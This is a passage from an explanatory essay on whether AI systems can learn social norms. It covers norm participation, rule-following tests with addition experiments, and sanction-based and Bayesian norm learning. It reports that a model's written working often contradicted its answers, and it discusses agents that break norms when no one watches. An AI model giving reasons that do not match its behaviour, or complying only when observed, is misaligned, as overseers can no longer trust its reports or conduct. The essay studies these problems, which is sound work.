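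Most of these requirements concern the machine's abilities, which researchers can try to test. The last concerns its standing, which depends on how other people treat it. A person can have either without the other. A newcomer who has never heard of the café's rules has standing, because the regulars will glare at her if she breaks one, but she can't yet follow them. The woman at the window may be able to follow the rules even though she has no standing. Whether a machine can *learn* a norm is mainly a question about ability, though a learner with no standing also misses the corrections that come with it.

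### Conforming and taking part

In *Norm Participation Grounds Language*, Schlangen (2022) distinguishes conforming to a norm from participating in it. A program that captions photographs learns something like "if the picture has these features, output 'there is a tiger'", and it conforms to that norm as far as its captions match the reference captions. A person who calls out "there is a tiger" is subject to norms about what she ought to believe and say. If she sees a tiger, she ought to believe that there is one, and therefore that there is a mammal. If she wants to tell an English speaker about it, she ought to say "there is a tiger". A friend can reply that it is only a large tabby cat, or reject the norm itself by asking, "Says who?"

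Participation shows in these disputes, which occasionally reach a court. In 1893 the US Supreme Court decided that tomatoes are vegetables for tax purposes, although botanically they are fruit. Participation also shows in what conversation analysts call repair, the work of sorting out errors and misunderstandings. Schlangen cites a study across several languages in which people attempted a repair about once every 1.4 minutes. In another study, about half of small infants' early attempts to communicate led to a repair.

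One objection is that a sufficiently accurate system would never need repair, so its conformity would look just like participation. Schlangen replies that this assumes a single correct set of norms that a dataset could contain, and no such set exists for a category like "weed", because people disagree about which plants are weeds. This answer works well for a captioning program that researchers score against fixed labels. It is less convincing for current chat models, which can ask what a user meant, defend an answer or withdraw it. How well they do so is an empirical question. But Schlangen also argues that a system, whatever its abilities, cannot "suffer the consequences" of what it says, so the organisation that deploys it has to take on its commitments.

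Browning and LeCun, in *AI Chatbots Don’t Care About Your Social Norms*, emphasise what people can lose by breaking norms. Someone who behaves boorishly on a first date may not get a second, and someone who lies about one thing makes others wonder what else they would lie about. They argue that chatbots loosely conform to norms but have no reputation to protect. A chatbot might apologise for a correct answer if a user said it was wrong.

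They were writing about GPT-3, ChatGPT and the first chatbots in Microsoft's Bing and Google's Bard, and some of their argument is out of date. They held that chatbots don't recognise that there are things they shouldn't say. The newer models Strimling and colleagues tested predicted Americans' ratings of appropriateness better than almost every participant, though predicting a rating isn't the same as applying it to oneself. They may well still be right that chatbots don't care, but caring doesn't seem necessary for being answerable. A shameless customer who never plans to come back still breaks the norm when he pushes into a queue, and the others still hold him to it.

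Fenoglio's argument rests almost entirely on standing. When a person talks to a language model, he argues, only the person enforces correctness, only humans are accountable, and the output has standing only if people take it up. He thinks this holds however capable the model becomes, because what matters is a position within a practice, and "no behavioral evidence can satisfy a positional criterion". No benchmark could refute this claim, but for the same reason it can't be used to predict how a model will behave.

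Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems such a position. If standing comes from how people treat one another, they could probably extend some of it to machines. People already hold companies to their promises, even though a company feels nothing when it loses a customer. The comparison is imperfect, since a company has employees who can respond to complaints.

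A machine can also help to create a norm without following one. Liapis and Panagopoulos examine how phrases that language models favour spread among people. They cite estimates that language models were used on at least 13.5 per cent of biomedical abstracts published in 2024, and had assisted with up to 24 per cent of the text in corporate press releases by late 2024. On their account, such a phrase can become a norm if people and institutions keep using it and build it into their practices, and it gets its authority from those people and institutions. Suppose a model drafts a sign for the café that reads "Please order before sitting down", and the regulars start frowning at people who sit down first. The café then has a new norm, but the model that helped to create it isn't bound by it.

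### Accuracy and the rule for addition

*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) applies Kripke's argument to tests of language models. A model's training data correspond to the pupil's past sums. Researchers usually check what a model has learned by measuring its accuracy on held-out examples, which it didn't see in training. But those examples only make the record a little longer, and it still fits many rules. High held-out accuracy therefore doesn't show that the model has acquired the rule people intended.

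To illustrate this, Barman and colleagues trained several small models on 50,000 additions each, with numbers up to a set length, and tested them on longer numbers. They counted an answer as correct only if every digit was right.

| Model | Longest numbers in training | Accuracy up to that length | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-135M | 6 digits | 94.7% | 15.9% | 0% |
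| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B with digit alignment | 20 digits | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |

The models had to give the sum immediately after the equals sign, without intermediate steps or tools. Many people would also struggle to add two 20-digit numbers that way. Digit alignment shows a model which digits to add together, but not how to carry. Barman and colleagues conclude that this added structure provided much of what the examples could not. The result also shows that a model can extend a pattern well beyond its examples if it starts with a suitable bias, and people presumably start with biases too.

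In a second experiment, the researchers gave larger models the rule itself, a procedure for adding one column at a time, and had them write down each stage before answering. Other prompts asked for the sum alone or for ordinary step-by-step working. The models had no tools, and the researchers switched off the Qwen3 models' built-in reasoning mode. With the supplied rule, Qwen3-32B solved 90 of 100 problems with five-digit numbers but only 39 of 100 with 35-digit numbers, while Llama-3.1-70B fell from 82 to zero. Qwen3-32B solved fewer of the 35-digit problems with the other prompts, 26 when asked for the sum alone and 14 with step-by-step working.

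Qwen3-32B's written working often did not match its answers. For 55,900 + 40,560, it wrote a zero for every digit of the result, so the last stage of its working would have given 100,000. It then correctly answered 96,460. Across all lengths, only 28 of its 594 correct sums matched the result of its own working. The paper's main text reports that the working was entirely right for 24 of the 90 correct five-digit sums, but an appendix reports no correct execution at all.

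This is a problem for any test of participation that relies on the reasons a system gives. A model might cite the café's rule and wait its turn without the rule having influenced what it did. People also sometimes give reasons that don't explain their behaviour.

Models with similar test scores can also differ in ability. Qwen3-32B solved 91.6 per cent of a set of word problems, and the smaller Qwen3-8B solved 90.2 per cent. When each model had to write a formula for one problem and apply it to another with the same structure but a different story and numbers, the larger model got 86.9 per cent right and the smaller one 72.0 per cent.

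Barman and colleagues argue that a system that had grasped addition should get gradually worse as numbers grow, whereas these small models collapsed just past the lengths they had trained on. That is good evidence that the models learned something narrower than addition, at least when they answer without intermediate steps. But the evidence doesn't depend on Kripke's argument. Kripke held that someone can mean plus and still make errors or run out of capacity, so on his view neither passing nor failing a test settles which rule a person follows. The researchers acknowledge that longer numbers also test whether a model can represent them at all, and that tools or training on intermediate steps might extend the range further.

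They chose arithmetic because every sum has a correct answer that doesn't depend on anyone's reaction, and they don't claim to have measured how language models fail in general. Social norms have no such answers. If 60 people turn up at the café and a second barista opens another till, the regulars themselves may not know who should go first, and they will settle it by talking and grumbling. A newcomer can watch them do this, whereas a model in the addition test receives no feedback. The warning about testing probably does apply to norms. A model that does well on held-out examples from familiar cafés may do badly at an unfamiliar one, and those examples won't reveal it.

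### Does the argument prove too much?

Kripke's argument was originally about people, and it applies to a child who learns to queue after seeing a finite number of queues. If finite use can't show that a model has acquired a rule, it can't show that a child has either. Barman and colleagues reply that a speaker takes part in an ongoing practice that holds them to a rule, while a model under test is only scored against a benchmark, a fixed record of past judgements. They concede that the practice determines which answers count as correct but doesn't explain what ability produces them. Their reply therefore distinguishes the child's standing in the practice from the model's, but leaves open whether the child has an ability that the model lacks.

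Even that difference is smaller for AI agents that work among people for long periods. Users can correct them, and a group can exclude one that breaks its norms. But correcting a machine isn't necessarily holding it to account, since a thermostat also changes what it does when someone turns the dial. An answerable agent would at least have to treat a complaint as a reason, and either contest it or change its behaviour in similar cases. An agent that did this reliably would meet much of Schlangen's description. It is less clear whether exclusion would be a consequence *for the agent*. Exclusion would be one in a limited sense if it kept the agent from reaching its goals, but Browning and LeCun have in mind something closer to shame.

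One objection is that none of this matters if the machine behaves well. *A Kripkensteinian Dispositionalism* gives this objection a philosophical basis. It accepts Kripke's conclusion that no criteria of correctness govern the use of words, but argues that people can communicate without them as long as their dispositions agree. On such a view, a machine whose dispositions matched the regulars' in every situation would have everything that matters for following their norms.

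For many practical purposes this seems right. A café owner deciding whether to let delivery robots join the queue needs to know whether they will wait their turn, even when the line stretches out of the door. That is a question about ability, and good behaviour in enough different conditions is the best evidence she could have. But if a robot pushes in and a customer complains, she also needs to know who has to answer for it, and she can't learn that from the robot's record of good queuing.

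## The view that norms are learned from sanctions

People would complain if a delivery robot pushed into the café's queue, whoever was responsible for the robot. Some researchers think a machine should learn from those complaints. On their view, a group's norms are whatever rules its members reliably enforce through punishment.

The view grew out of a theory of law. In *What is Law?*, Hadfield and Weingast (2012) asked how a group could deter wrongdoing with no central authority, and built a model in which the members do all the punishing. They had real cases in mind, including medieval Iceland, Gold Rush California and the merchant guilds of medieval Europe.

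### Classification comes before rules

The model starts with a classification institution, which sorts actions into punishable and not punishable. This can be a court, a chief or nobody in particular, as at the café, where people can learn the classification only by asking the regulars or watching what they glare at. Ordinary members then punish offenders, and punishment covers anything that leaves the offender worse off, from mockery to exclusion. If members punish the punishable actions reliably enough, self-interested people avoid them and the group settles into a stable pattern, an equilibrium that includes the norms.

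The model, which Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell (2026) set out in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, doesn't start with rules. They explain that if a group has a rule, it already counts some act as wrong and people already expect consequences for whoever does it. The model is supposed to explain how those two things come together, so it treats them separately at the start. A group can also have one without the other. A sign in the café that reads "No phone calls" classifies calls as punishable, but if nobody ever objects to a call, the café has no norm against them.

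Most theories of norms are about why people comply. If norms are learned from sanctions, compliance is easy to explain, because people avoid what others punish. The harder problem is getting people to punish on behalf of someone else, which economists call third-party punishment. Suppose a customer cuts in front of the last person in a queue. The time he saves is worth 3 points to him, and each glare takes away 1. If only the woman he pushed past glares, he is still 2 points ahead. He would be better off queuing only if at least four people glared, including three who lost nothing when he cut in.

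Those three also have to pick the same target. Say there are six other people in the café, three who object to queue-jumping and three who object to phone calls. Neither act draws the four glares needed to deter it. If all six instead share a list that includes both acts, each act draws six. The classification therefore has to be shared, so in the model, enforcement is a coordination problem, like choosing which wall to queue along.

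Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell say it is an open question why anyone bothers to glare at wrongdoers. People may have an innate taste for punishing them. Punishing may itself be a norm, so that people who don't punish are punished too. Or people may punish to signal that they still support the order and don't want it to collapse. The last two explanations require only self-interest, so they could apply to machines as well as people. The International Center for Law & Economics, in its summary of *What is Law?*, describes the model as an existence proof. The model shows that order without central enforcement is possible, but doesn't predict when it will arise.

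Small groups can settle their classifications by talking. Larger groups contain more kinds of people and behaviour, so they run into more gaps and disagreements. They benefit from having an identifiable institution that resolves these. The institution also lets a group change its rules without losing order. For example, a legislature can require seatbelts, and after a while people wear them and expect others to.

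Hadfield and Weingast's theory, like that of Leibo and colleagues but unlike Bicchieri's, does not allow for norms that nobody enforces. In their theory, a sanction changes an act's consequences for the actor, whereas in Leibo's it changes the actor's prediction of what someone like itself would do.

### The case for normative competence

Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to AI agents that act for people over long periods with little supervision. Their example is a test proposed by Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, in which an AI system has to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform within a few months. To do this, an agent would have to choose suppliers, write advertisements and perhaps hire people. Its owner couldn't foresee every choice it would face, so its instructions would have gaps.

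People also work under incomplete instructions, and fill the gaps by appealing to laws and norms. But laws and norms have gaps too. Classification institutions exist partly to fill them as cases arise, and nobody can work out all their decisions beforehand. Even then, whether anyone will punish a given act depends on how officials and ordinary people behave at the time.

In one of their cases, a supplier's salesperson sends emails disparaging a racial group or a political party. One community might expect a retailer to drop the supplier over the racial remarks but not over the political ones. Another might consider a salesperson's opinions irrelevant to business. A third might object to personal attacks on anyone. The appropriate response depends on the community, and an agent with a fixed list of democratic values couldn't tell which one it was in.

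They conclude that an agent needs normative competence, the ability to detect sanctions, attribute them to particular behaviour and adjust. It has to use this ability when it acts, because developers can't load the state of a community's norms in advance. Fixed training can also preserve norms that people have dropped. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* gives the example of training a robot on children's stories, which may reflect parenting norms 10 or 20 years out of date.

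This is a good argument against relying on values fixed in training, but a weaker one against training as a source of norms. A developer has to give a system normative competence somehow, and training is the obvious way. Language models can also learn in context, so a model with fixed weights doesn't necessarily have fixed norms. And some norms, such as the one against taking bribes, change slowly enough that an agent would benefit from knowing them at the start. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell themselves describe the existing methods as worth pursuing.

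They also want AI agents to punish firms that break norms. A firm that cheats now risks other firms refusing to deal with it. If AI agents replaced human buyers and bought from whoever was cheapest, that risk would fall, and a norm that depended on those refusals could weaken even though no machine had broken it.

### What they propose to build

Their technical agenda begins by defining what the agent doesn't know. They write the normative environment as

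θ = (C, σ, π*)

where *C* is the community's classification of actions, σ describes how members respond to violations, and π* is the pattern of behaviour that results. The agent starts with beliefs about which environment it is in and updates them on the feedback it gets. Its reward includes both the material results of its actions and the sanctions it can expect.

An agent is ε-competent over a range of communities if it does at most ε worse than an agent that knew each community's θ from the start. ε can't always be zero. If the only way to discover one of the café's rules is to break it and get glared at, even an ideal newcomer gets one glare that an informed customer avoids. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell hypothesise that human communities are easier to learn than this example suggests, because they have many rules and recognisable institutions.

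The agent would have to recognise quiet sanctions, such as a customer who stops calling, as well as open ones. It would have to forecast how people would respond to an act it hasn't tried, and know whom to ask when it is unsure. It would also have to tell its owner the possible consequences of breaking a norm, and distinguish a deliberate challenge to a norm from a mistake. Finally, it would have to learn which features of sanctioning hold across communities, a problem that others have made into a separate research programme.

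The rest of the agenda concerns institutions that machines could consult. Certificate authorities, which now vouch for the identity of websites, could also vouch for how an agent behaves. Reputation networks could record how agents treated earlier partners. Registries that platforms now use to recognise illegal images could also cover other material that a community rejects.

The most ambitious proposal is for "Model Specification Institutions". Citizens' assemblies, expert panels or juries would write down a community's standards and produce examples of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. Developers could train agents on the examples, and an agent could submit a hard case and get a ruling while it worked. A retailers' association might set one up to keep its members' agents from giving in to political pressure over suppliers.

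An agent with a reliable source of rulings would have much less need to detect sanctions, so these institutions partly substitute for competence. They would probably work best where a community already has formal procedures. They wouldn't cover informal norms such as where to stand in a café, which a newcomer would still have to learn by watching people's faces.

### An agent that learns from a public record

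Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, had already built agents that detect sanctions and adjust to them. The agents act in a simple two-dimensional game world and can zap each other with a beam. Each agent learns by reinforcement, adjusting its behaviour to get more reward, and the researchers added three things to this design.

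1. **A public record.** Whenever one agent is in range to zap another, the game records what the potential zapper saw, *c*, and whether it fired, *z*. Firing (*z* = 1) counts as disapproval and holding fire (*z* = 0) as approval. Every agent can see the whole record.
2. **A classifier.** Each agent trains its own network Ψ on the record to estimate the probability that the group would disapprove of what is in view. Training minimises the average of −*z* log Ψ(*c*) − (1 − *z*) log(1 − Ψ(*c*)), which is large when the network is confident and wrong.
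3. **A motive to punish with the group.** If an agent zaps when its classifier gives disapproval a probability of at least 0.5, it receives a bonus α. If it zaps when the probability is lower, it pays a penalty β. Holding fire earns nothing.

In the main experiments, β was twice α. Agents get no direct reward for complying. They have to learn to comply from being zapped, since an agent zapped twice in quick succession loses 10 points and is out of play for a while.

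In one game, 16 agents eat red, green and blue berries. Berries of each colour grow faster the more of the field that colour takes up, so everyone does best if the whole field is one colour. But replanting takes time that an agent could spend eating. Half the agents get double reward from red berries and the other half from green. In the other game, apples grow well only if the agents clean up one of two kinds of pollution and leave the other. Agents take on the colour of the last thing they planted or cleaned, and those that only eat tend to turn grey, so freeloaders are easy to spot.

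Vinitsky and colleagues compared groups of these agents with groups that used an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm, in 20 runs of the berry game and 10 of the pollution game. With the classifier, the most common berry colour came to cover more than half the field on average, and total reward rose in both games, even counting the reward lost through punishment. The number of zaps stayed about the same in the berry game and rose in the pollution game, so the gain came from agents zapping different targets rather than zapping less.

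Some groups settled on blue, though none of their agents liked blue best. If the agents' early random behaviour happened to include slightly more planting of blue and slightly more zapping of agents that didn't plant it, the classifiers learned this pattern and the agents enforced it. Vinitsky and colleagues point out that human norms are arbitrary in the same way.

The agents did learn from sanctions, but they had a lot of help from a public record of every reaction, which most newcomers don't get. When they learned only from the zaps they saw themselves, they still did better than the comparison agents, but not as well as with the full record. The record also counts a zap as disapproval even when an agent zaps a rival simply to get to a berry first. The researchers suggest that the earliest "norm" may have been just to zap whoever might compete for a visible berry. Not zapping counts as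 approval, though a café customer who says nothing to a queue-jumper may just be avoiding a scene.

These agents also created their norms together from nothing, so they usually planted the colour they enforced. An agent that only copied the majority would have looked much the same.

### Why pointless rules can help

If newcomers learn norms from sanctions, they can learn more from a group that punishes more things. This may help explain why people enforce so many rules that seem to do nothing. In *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) call a rule "silly" if following it brings no direct material benefit to anyone else, even if it is meaningful to the people who follow it.

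Their example is arrow-making among the Awá, a group of hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers and keep the arrows warm in smoke. Over nine foraging trips in one season they carried 402 arrows and used nine, since they shot most of their game with a shotgun. A machine that watched them to learn how to make a working arrow might leave out the smoke and the dark feathers. But one man makes his arrows very long and with bright feathers, and the others mock him for it. Their mockery is the best evidence that the practice is a norm and not just a habit.

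Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then modelled how such rules could be useful. Each of 100 agents either always punishes violations or never does. The agents meet in pairs, one as the potential victim of a violation and the other as a bystander. If an important rule is at stake, the victim gains 1 when the bystander is a punisher and loses 1 when not. With a proportion θ of punishers, the victim's average payoff is

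θ − (1 − θ) = 2θ − 1

before costs, so the group is worth belonging to only if more than half its members punish. Nothing is at stake for the victim under a silly rule, but she still finds out whether the bystander is a punisher. Punishers pay a small cost in every meeting to signal what they are.

Agents leave when they no longer expect to gain from staying. In one simulation, 60 per cent of members were punishers, and newly uncertain agents gave their prior belief about that share the weight of about two observations. After meeting one non-punisher, such an agent lowers her estimate of the share from 0.6 to 0.4, which is below the break-even point for staying. If her prior belief had carried the weight of 50 observations, her estimate would have fallen only to 0.59. Silly rules let uncertain agents collect more observations before much is at stake. When signalling reduced payoffs only slightly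 and nine in ten interactions concerned silly rules, around 75 per cent of groups still existed after 250 time steps, with 50 members on average. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members even when they survived.

Groups with many silly rules collapsed sooner when the true share of punishers was 40 per cent, a level at which members would do better to leave. When agents were already confident about the share, silly rules only lowered their payoffs. At a signalling cost of 0.02, a punisher in a group where nine in ten rules are silly loses 0.2 over ten meetings. The one important meeting among them brings her only 0.1 on average, because she is the victim half the time. The simulated groups in that position collapsed quickly.

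In this model everyone already knows the rules, so agents learn only whether the group still enforces them. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made agents learn what to avoid as well. Eight agents at a time gathered berries worth 4 points each. Pink berries were poisonous and cut the value of later berries to 1 point, but only after 100 time steps. By then an agent had usually eaten many other berries and couldn't tell which one had poisoned it.

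The researchers compared three sets of rules. One had no taboos. In another, eating a pink berry marked an agent by changing its colour, which the other agents could see but it could not. In the last, eating a harmless teal berry had the same effect. An agent that was zapped always lost 35 points. The agent that fired lost 20 points if the target was unmarked and gained 15 if it was marked. The arrangement resembles that of medieval Iceland, where an official called the law speaker could declare an act unlawful but left it to ordinary people to shun the outlaw or take his property.

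Without taboos, the agents never learned to avoid the poison. They did learn with either set of taboos, because a zap comes much sooner than the poison's effects. Groups with the pointless teal taboo also earned more for part of the training. Their advantage was clear in the fourth and fifth of ten training periods (p = 0.0005 and p = 0.003) and weaker in the sixth. The researchers argue that chasing and zapping an offender is the same skill whatever the offence, so more offences give agents more practice, and that good enforcement then makes it easier to learn what to avoid.

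Among the 15 populations with only the pink taboo, those that punished more early on spent less time poisoned later, with a strong correlation of −0.79. Among the 15 with both taboos, the correlation was −0.39, which could easily be due to chance.

The teal berry is the most useful part of this experiment for distinguishing norms from habits. It was as good to eat as any other harmless berry, but only agents trained under the taboo learned to avoid it. Their behaviour changed with what the group punished, even though the food stayed the same. However, the researchers set the taboos and rewarded agents for enforcing them, so the experiment doesn't show agents discovering who counts as an offender.

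### Working out whom a group listens to

A newcomer may also face several would-be authorities. Suppose the café's manager tells people to queue on the left and an elderly regular tells them to queue on the right. The newcomer needs to know which of them the other customers back up. *Normative Modules* (Sarkar, Blair and colleagues, 2024) describes a component that lets a language-model agent work this out.

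They put agents running on GPT-4 into a farming village called Skymeadow, where people can pick five kinds of fruit. At the start of each round, named chieftains announce which fruit everyone should pick. The other villagers follow fixed policies and criticise anyone who picks the wrong fruit, while the newcomer is told only to be a good citizen. Before acting, an agent with the module predicts whether the community would criticise a possible action, and whether each chieftain would. It then gives more weight to chieftains whose predicted reactions match the community's. In a common version of the algorithm, each mismatch halves a chieftain's weight, so three mismatches reduce it from 1 to an eighth.

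In the first experiment, one chieftain told everyone to pick apples, but the villagers picked something else and criticised people who obeyed. With five villagers, the agent with the module almost entirely stopped picking apples, while an agent without it kept picking many. With only one villager, the agent with the module still made mistakes, and it made more when there were more kinds of fruit to choose from. In the second experiment, there were several chieftains and the villagers followed one of them. The agent with the module picked that chieftain's fruit at least 90 per cent of the time in every setting, and the agent without it often failed to.

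This evidence is fairly limited. Sarkar and colleagues ran each setting three times, with a model that much stronger ones have since replaced, and a newer model might do as well without the module. The villagers' words also sometimes contradict their behaviour. In a published transcript, they complain hour after hour that everyone is rushing to harvest apples, while nearly all of them pick bananas.

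More seriously, the villagers all pick the fruit that they criticise others for not picking, so a newcomer who ignored the chieftains and the criticism and copied its neighbours would get the right answer in both experiments. To show that the agent learned from sanctions, researchers would need villagers who mostly do one thing and punish people for it, or who all do something but don't mind when others don't. Some tests of language models from 2026 separate what people do from what they punish in this way.

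### Rare, mistaken and unjust sanctions

As with prediction, a norm that hardly anyone breaks gives the learner little evidence, and Vinitsky and colleagues may have run into this problem. They normally stopped training the classifiers partway through. When they let the training continue, total reward rose sharply early on and then fell. They couldn't establish why. One possibility is that once agents had stopped doing something, the classifiers got no more examples of it and stopped classifying it as something the group disapproved of, so the behaviour could return.

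People manage partly because they have other evidence. They hear stories about past offenders, read signs and ask. They can also infer the rules from what others avoid, though learning from compliance is a separate approach. The proposed institutions would help too, since they could issue a ruling before anyone breaks the rule. But a learner that uses any of these is no longer learning from sanctions alone.

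A learner can also mistake other behaviour for a sanction. A driver may honk to warn someone rather than scold them. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes raises a deeper problem in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*. People and other animals tend to like what is familiar, and unexpected events put them on edge. She argues that much enforcement may just be people acting friendly towards those who behave in familiar ways and unfriendly towards those who don't. If she is right, some glares are just reactions to unusual behaviour, and a learner that took every cold look as a sanction would mistake the group's habits for norms.

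A penalty alone also doesn't show whether an act was wrong, because a charge for an extra coffee and a fine for spilling one can be the same amount. *Punish and Voice*, a study of cooperation in a public-goods game, reports that punishment increased cooperation when it came with a message about the norm. People at the café usually give such a message by telling a queue-jumper what he did wrong, whereas Vinitsky's agents received only the zap.

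A group can enforce unjust norms as reliably as just ones. If the shopkeepers in a town punish each other for serving customers of another race, the town has a stable normative order by Hadfield and Weingast's definition, and a competent agent there would learn to turn those customers away. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell want agents to respond to *fair* punishment and to institutions under democratic control, but their model has no standard for which punishments are fair, so that standard has to come from somewhere else. This is a reason not to build agents that obey whatever a group enforces, but it doesn't show that they can't learn norms, since a visitor who works out an unjust norm has still learned it.

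### When nobody is watching

An agent that only avoids penalties has a reason to break a norm whenever it can get away with it. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell accept this, and distinguish competence from compliance. A compliant agent keeps to the community's classifications even when a violation would probably go unpunished. They measure compliance by "sanction regret", which is how many more punishable acts an agent commits, seen or unseen, than it would if it followed the community's equilibrium behaviour. Later acts count for less.

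The underlying idea comes from Adam Smith, who wrote that a moral person wants to avoid *deserving* blame, not just receiving it. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* suggests a related way to measure motivation, by how much a person's compliance depends on outside reward. Researchers could apply this measure to machines by removing the sanctions and observing how much they still comply.

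Köster and colleagues came close to doing this. They took agents out of training at various stages and put each one alone in a room with a single berry. Agents from groups with taboos avoided the taboo berries, even though no other agent was there to zap them. There are simpler explanations for this than compliance for its own sake. In training, a mark stayed on an agent after it had eaten, so eating unseen could still lead to a zap later. The agents had also stopped learning by this stage, so they may have been repeating a habit. An agent that better understood when it was being watched might well have eaten the berry.

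An agent that behaves badly only in private may still have learned what the group requires. A customer who pushes in only when the café is full of strangers knows that he shouldn't, and his timing shows it. The agent's bad behaviour is a problem of motivation, and a serious one for anybody who deploys it. But an agent that had learned only which acts are penalised and when would behave the same way.

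### Enforcing a norm on others

Defenders of the sanction view can also point to agents that object when somebody else pushes into a queue. An agent that only wants to avoid penalties has no obvious reason to do this, particularly if it loses something by objecting. If it does object, it is applying the standard to someone else's conduct. Looking for enforcement also helps to exclude animals that are unlikely to have norms. *Normative Expectations in Human and Nonhuman Animals* describes female fruit flies that come to prefer males of a particular colour after watching other females mate with them, so that the preference becomes a local tradition. Conforming to what others do hardly seems enough for a norm, and one natural suggestion is that the flies lack enforcement.

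The learning experiments support treating enforcement as separate from compliance. In Köster's groups, agents became good at punishing before they learned to avoid the taboo berries. The game changed an offender's colour, so an agent could enforce the rule perfectly by zapping anyone with a mark, without knowing which berry was taboo. Vinitsky's agents had to work out which colours drew disapproval, which is more like learning a norm. But in both experiments the researchers rewarded agents for punishing the right targets, so the worry about penalties applies to enforcement too, since agents may punish only to earn the reward.

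Groups also differ in how they punish. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* describes informal rules about enforcement, known as metanorms, which vary a lot between societies. A newcomer who shoves a queue-jumper in a café where people only cough has learned the norm against queue-jumping but not the local norm for enforcing it. A newcomer who says nothing may have learned both, since many people in Milgram's ticket queues let the intruder stay.

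Enforcement is better evidence when the agent gets no reward for it and no label identifying the offender. The agent would also have to tolerate unusual but permitted behaviour, because otherwise Heyes's explanation would account for the enforcement. A robot that objected to a queue-jumper but ignored the man in the T-shirt would be making the same distinction as the regulars.

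## The view that norms are rules to be inferred

A newcomer who never sees anyone glare can still learn from the café's queue. Customers in a hurry would rather go straight to the counter, so if they wait, they may be following a rule. Some researchers build machines that reason this way. The machine has a list of possible rules, each stated explicitly, and works out which best explain what people do.

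Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) developed this idea in detail in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*. Their learner assumes that the agents around it share some norms and mostly follow them while pursuing their own interests. When an agent passes up something it would normally want, the learner treats this as evidence of a norm.

### Adding norms to a game

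A Markov game is a standard model of several agents acting over time. At each step the agents choose actions, the state of the world changes and each agent gets a reward. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan add norms to it. A norm ν is a function that takes an agent's history *h* and returns 1 if the agent has violated the norm and 0 if it hasn't. Each agent gives every possible norm a probability *P*(ν) of being in force, and has a cost *C*(ν) for violating it. Its reward *R* then becomes

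R′ = R − Σ P(ν) C(ν) ν(h)

so a norm that the agent is 50 per cent sure of deters it half as much as one it is certain of.

The norms come in two forms. A prohibition rules out actions that have a certain effect, such as moving onto a square that holds apples and belongs to someone else. An obligation has a trigger, a goal and a deadline. For example, a cleaner who finds the river more than 30 per cent polluted must clean it within 20 steps.

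An agent normally plans to collect as much reward as it can without breaking a prohibition. When something triggers an obligation, it stops collecting, plans a route to the goal, and then resumes collecting. The agent is rarely certain of the norms, so it either obeys every norm it considers at least 95 per cent likely, or draws a set of norms at random according to their probabilities, obeys those for a few steps and draws again.

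The learner uses the same planner to interpret other agents. For each candidate norm, it calculates how likely another agent's action *a* would be if that norm were in force, and updates its belief by Bayes' rule:

P(ν | a) ∝ P(a | ν) P(ν)

Suppose an agent walks around an apple on a neighbour's land. Without a norm against taking it, the agent would probably have eaten the apple, so the detour is evidence of a property norm.

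Two simplifications make the inference manageable. The learner assumes that everyone else already knows the norms, so it doesn't have to work out what each agent believes. It also updates its belief about each norm separately, as if no other norm existed. The experiments used 68 candidate norms, which can form about 3 × 10²⁰ different sets, but separate updating needs only 68 calculations per observation.

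### When compliance is evidence

An invented example shows how much a learner can infer from watching people comply. Suppose a newcomer wonders whether a café has a rule against sitting in a certain corner. If there is a rule, people who could sit there do so 5 per cent of the time. Without a rule, they sit there 30 per cent of the time in a café where the corner is by a sunny window, and 5 per cent of the time in a café where it is draughty.

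| Observation | Probability with the rule | Probability without it | Odds in favour of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten people avoid the sunny corner | 0.95¹⁰ = 0.60 | 0.70¹⁰ = 0.028 | 21 to 1 |
| Ten people avoid the draughty corner | 0.95¹⁰ = 0.60 | 0.95¹⁰ = 0.60 | 1 to 1 |
| One person sits in the draughty corner and gets a glare | 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04 | 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 | 80 to 1 |

The last row is based on the assumption that people glare at 80 per cent of those who sit there if there is a rule, and at 1 per cent if there isn't. At the draughty corner, the newcomer would learn a great deal from a single glare but nothing from seeing people avoid the spot a thousand times. A glare at the sunny corner would favour the rule by only about 13 to 1, because somebody sitting there at all is evidence against a rule.

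The newcomer's conclusion also depends on how probable a rule seemed at the start. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan gave each candidate norm an initial probability of 5 per cent. From there, ten avoidances of the sunny corner would raise the probability of a rule to about 53 per cent, and it would take 20 to pass 95 per cent. One glare at the draughty corner would raise the probability of a rule there to about 81 per cent.

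Compliance is therefore evidence of a norm only when people had some reason to act otherwise, so waiting in a queue is better evidence than wearing a coat in winter. The learner can also partly solve the problem of equally common acts by comparing what people do with what they would have done without a norm.

To make that comparison, the learner has to know what people want. A machine that didn't know people dislike the cold would mistake coats for a requirement. But this knowledge could also lead it to miss a real norm. At the café where the regulars shun anyone without a coat, it would assume people wore coats because of the weather until it saw the shunning, or saw people wearing coats even on a warm day. The calculation also treats the ten avoidances as independent. If everyone stayed out of the sunny corner because the floor was wet, the avoidances would be much weaker evidence of a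 norm.

### How fast the newcomers learned

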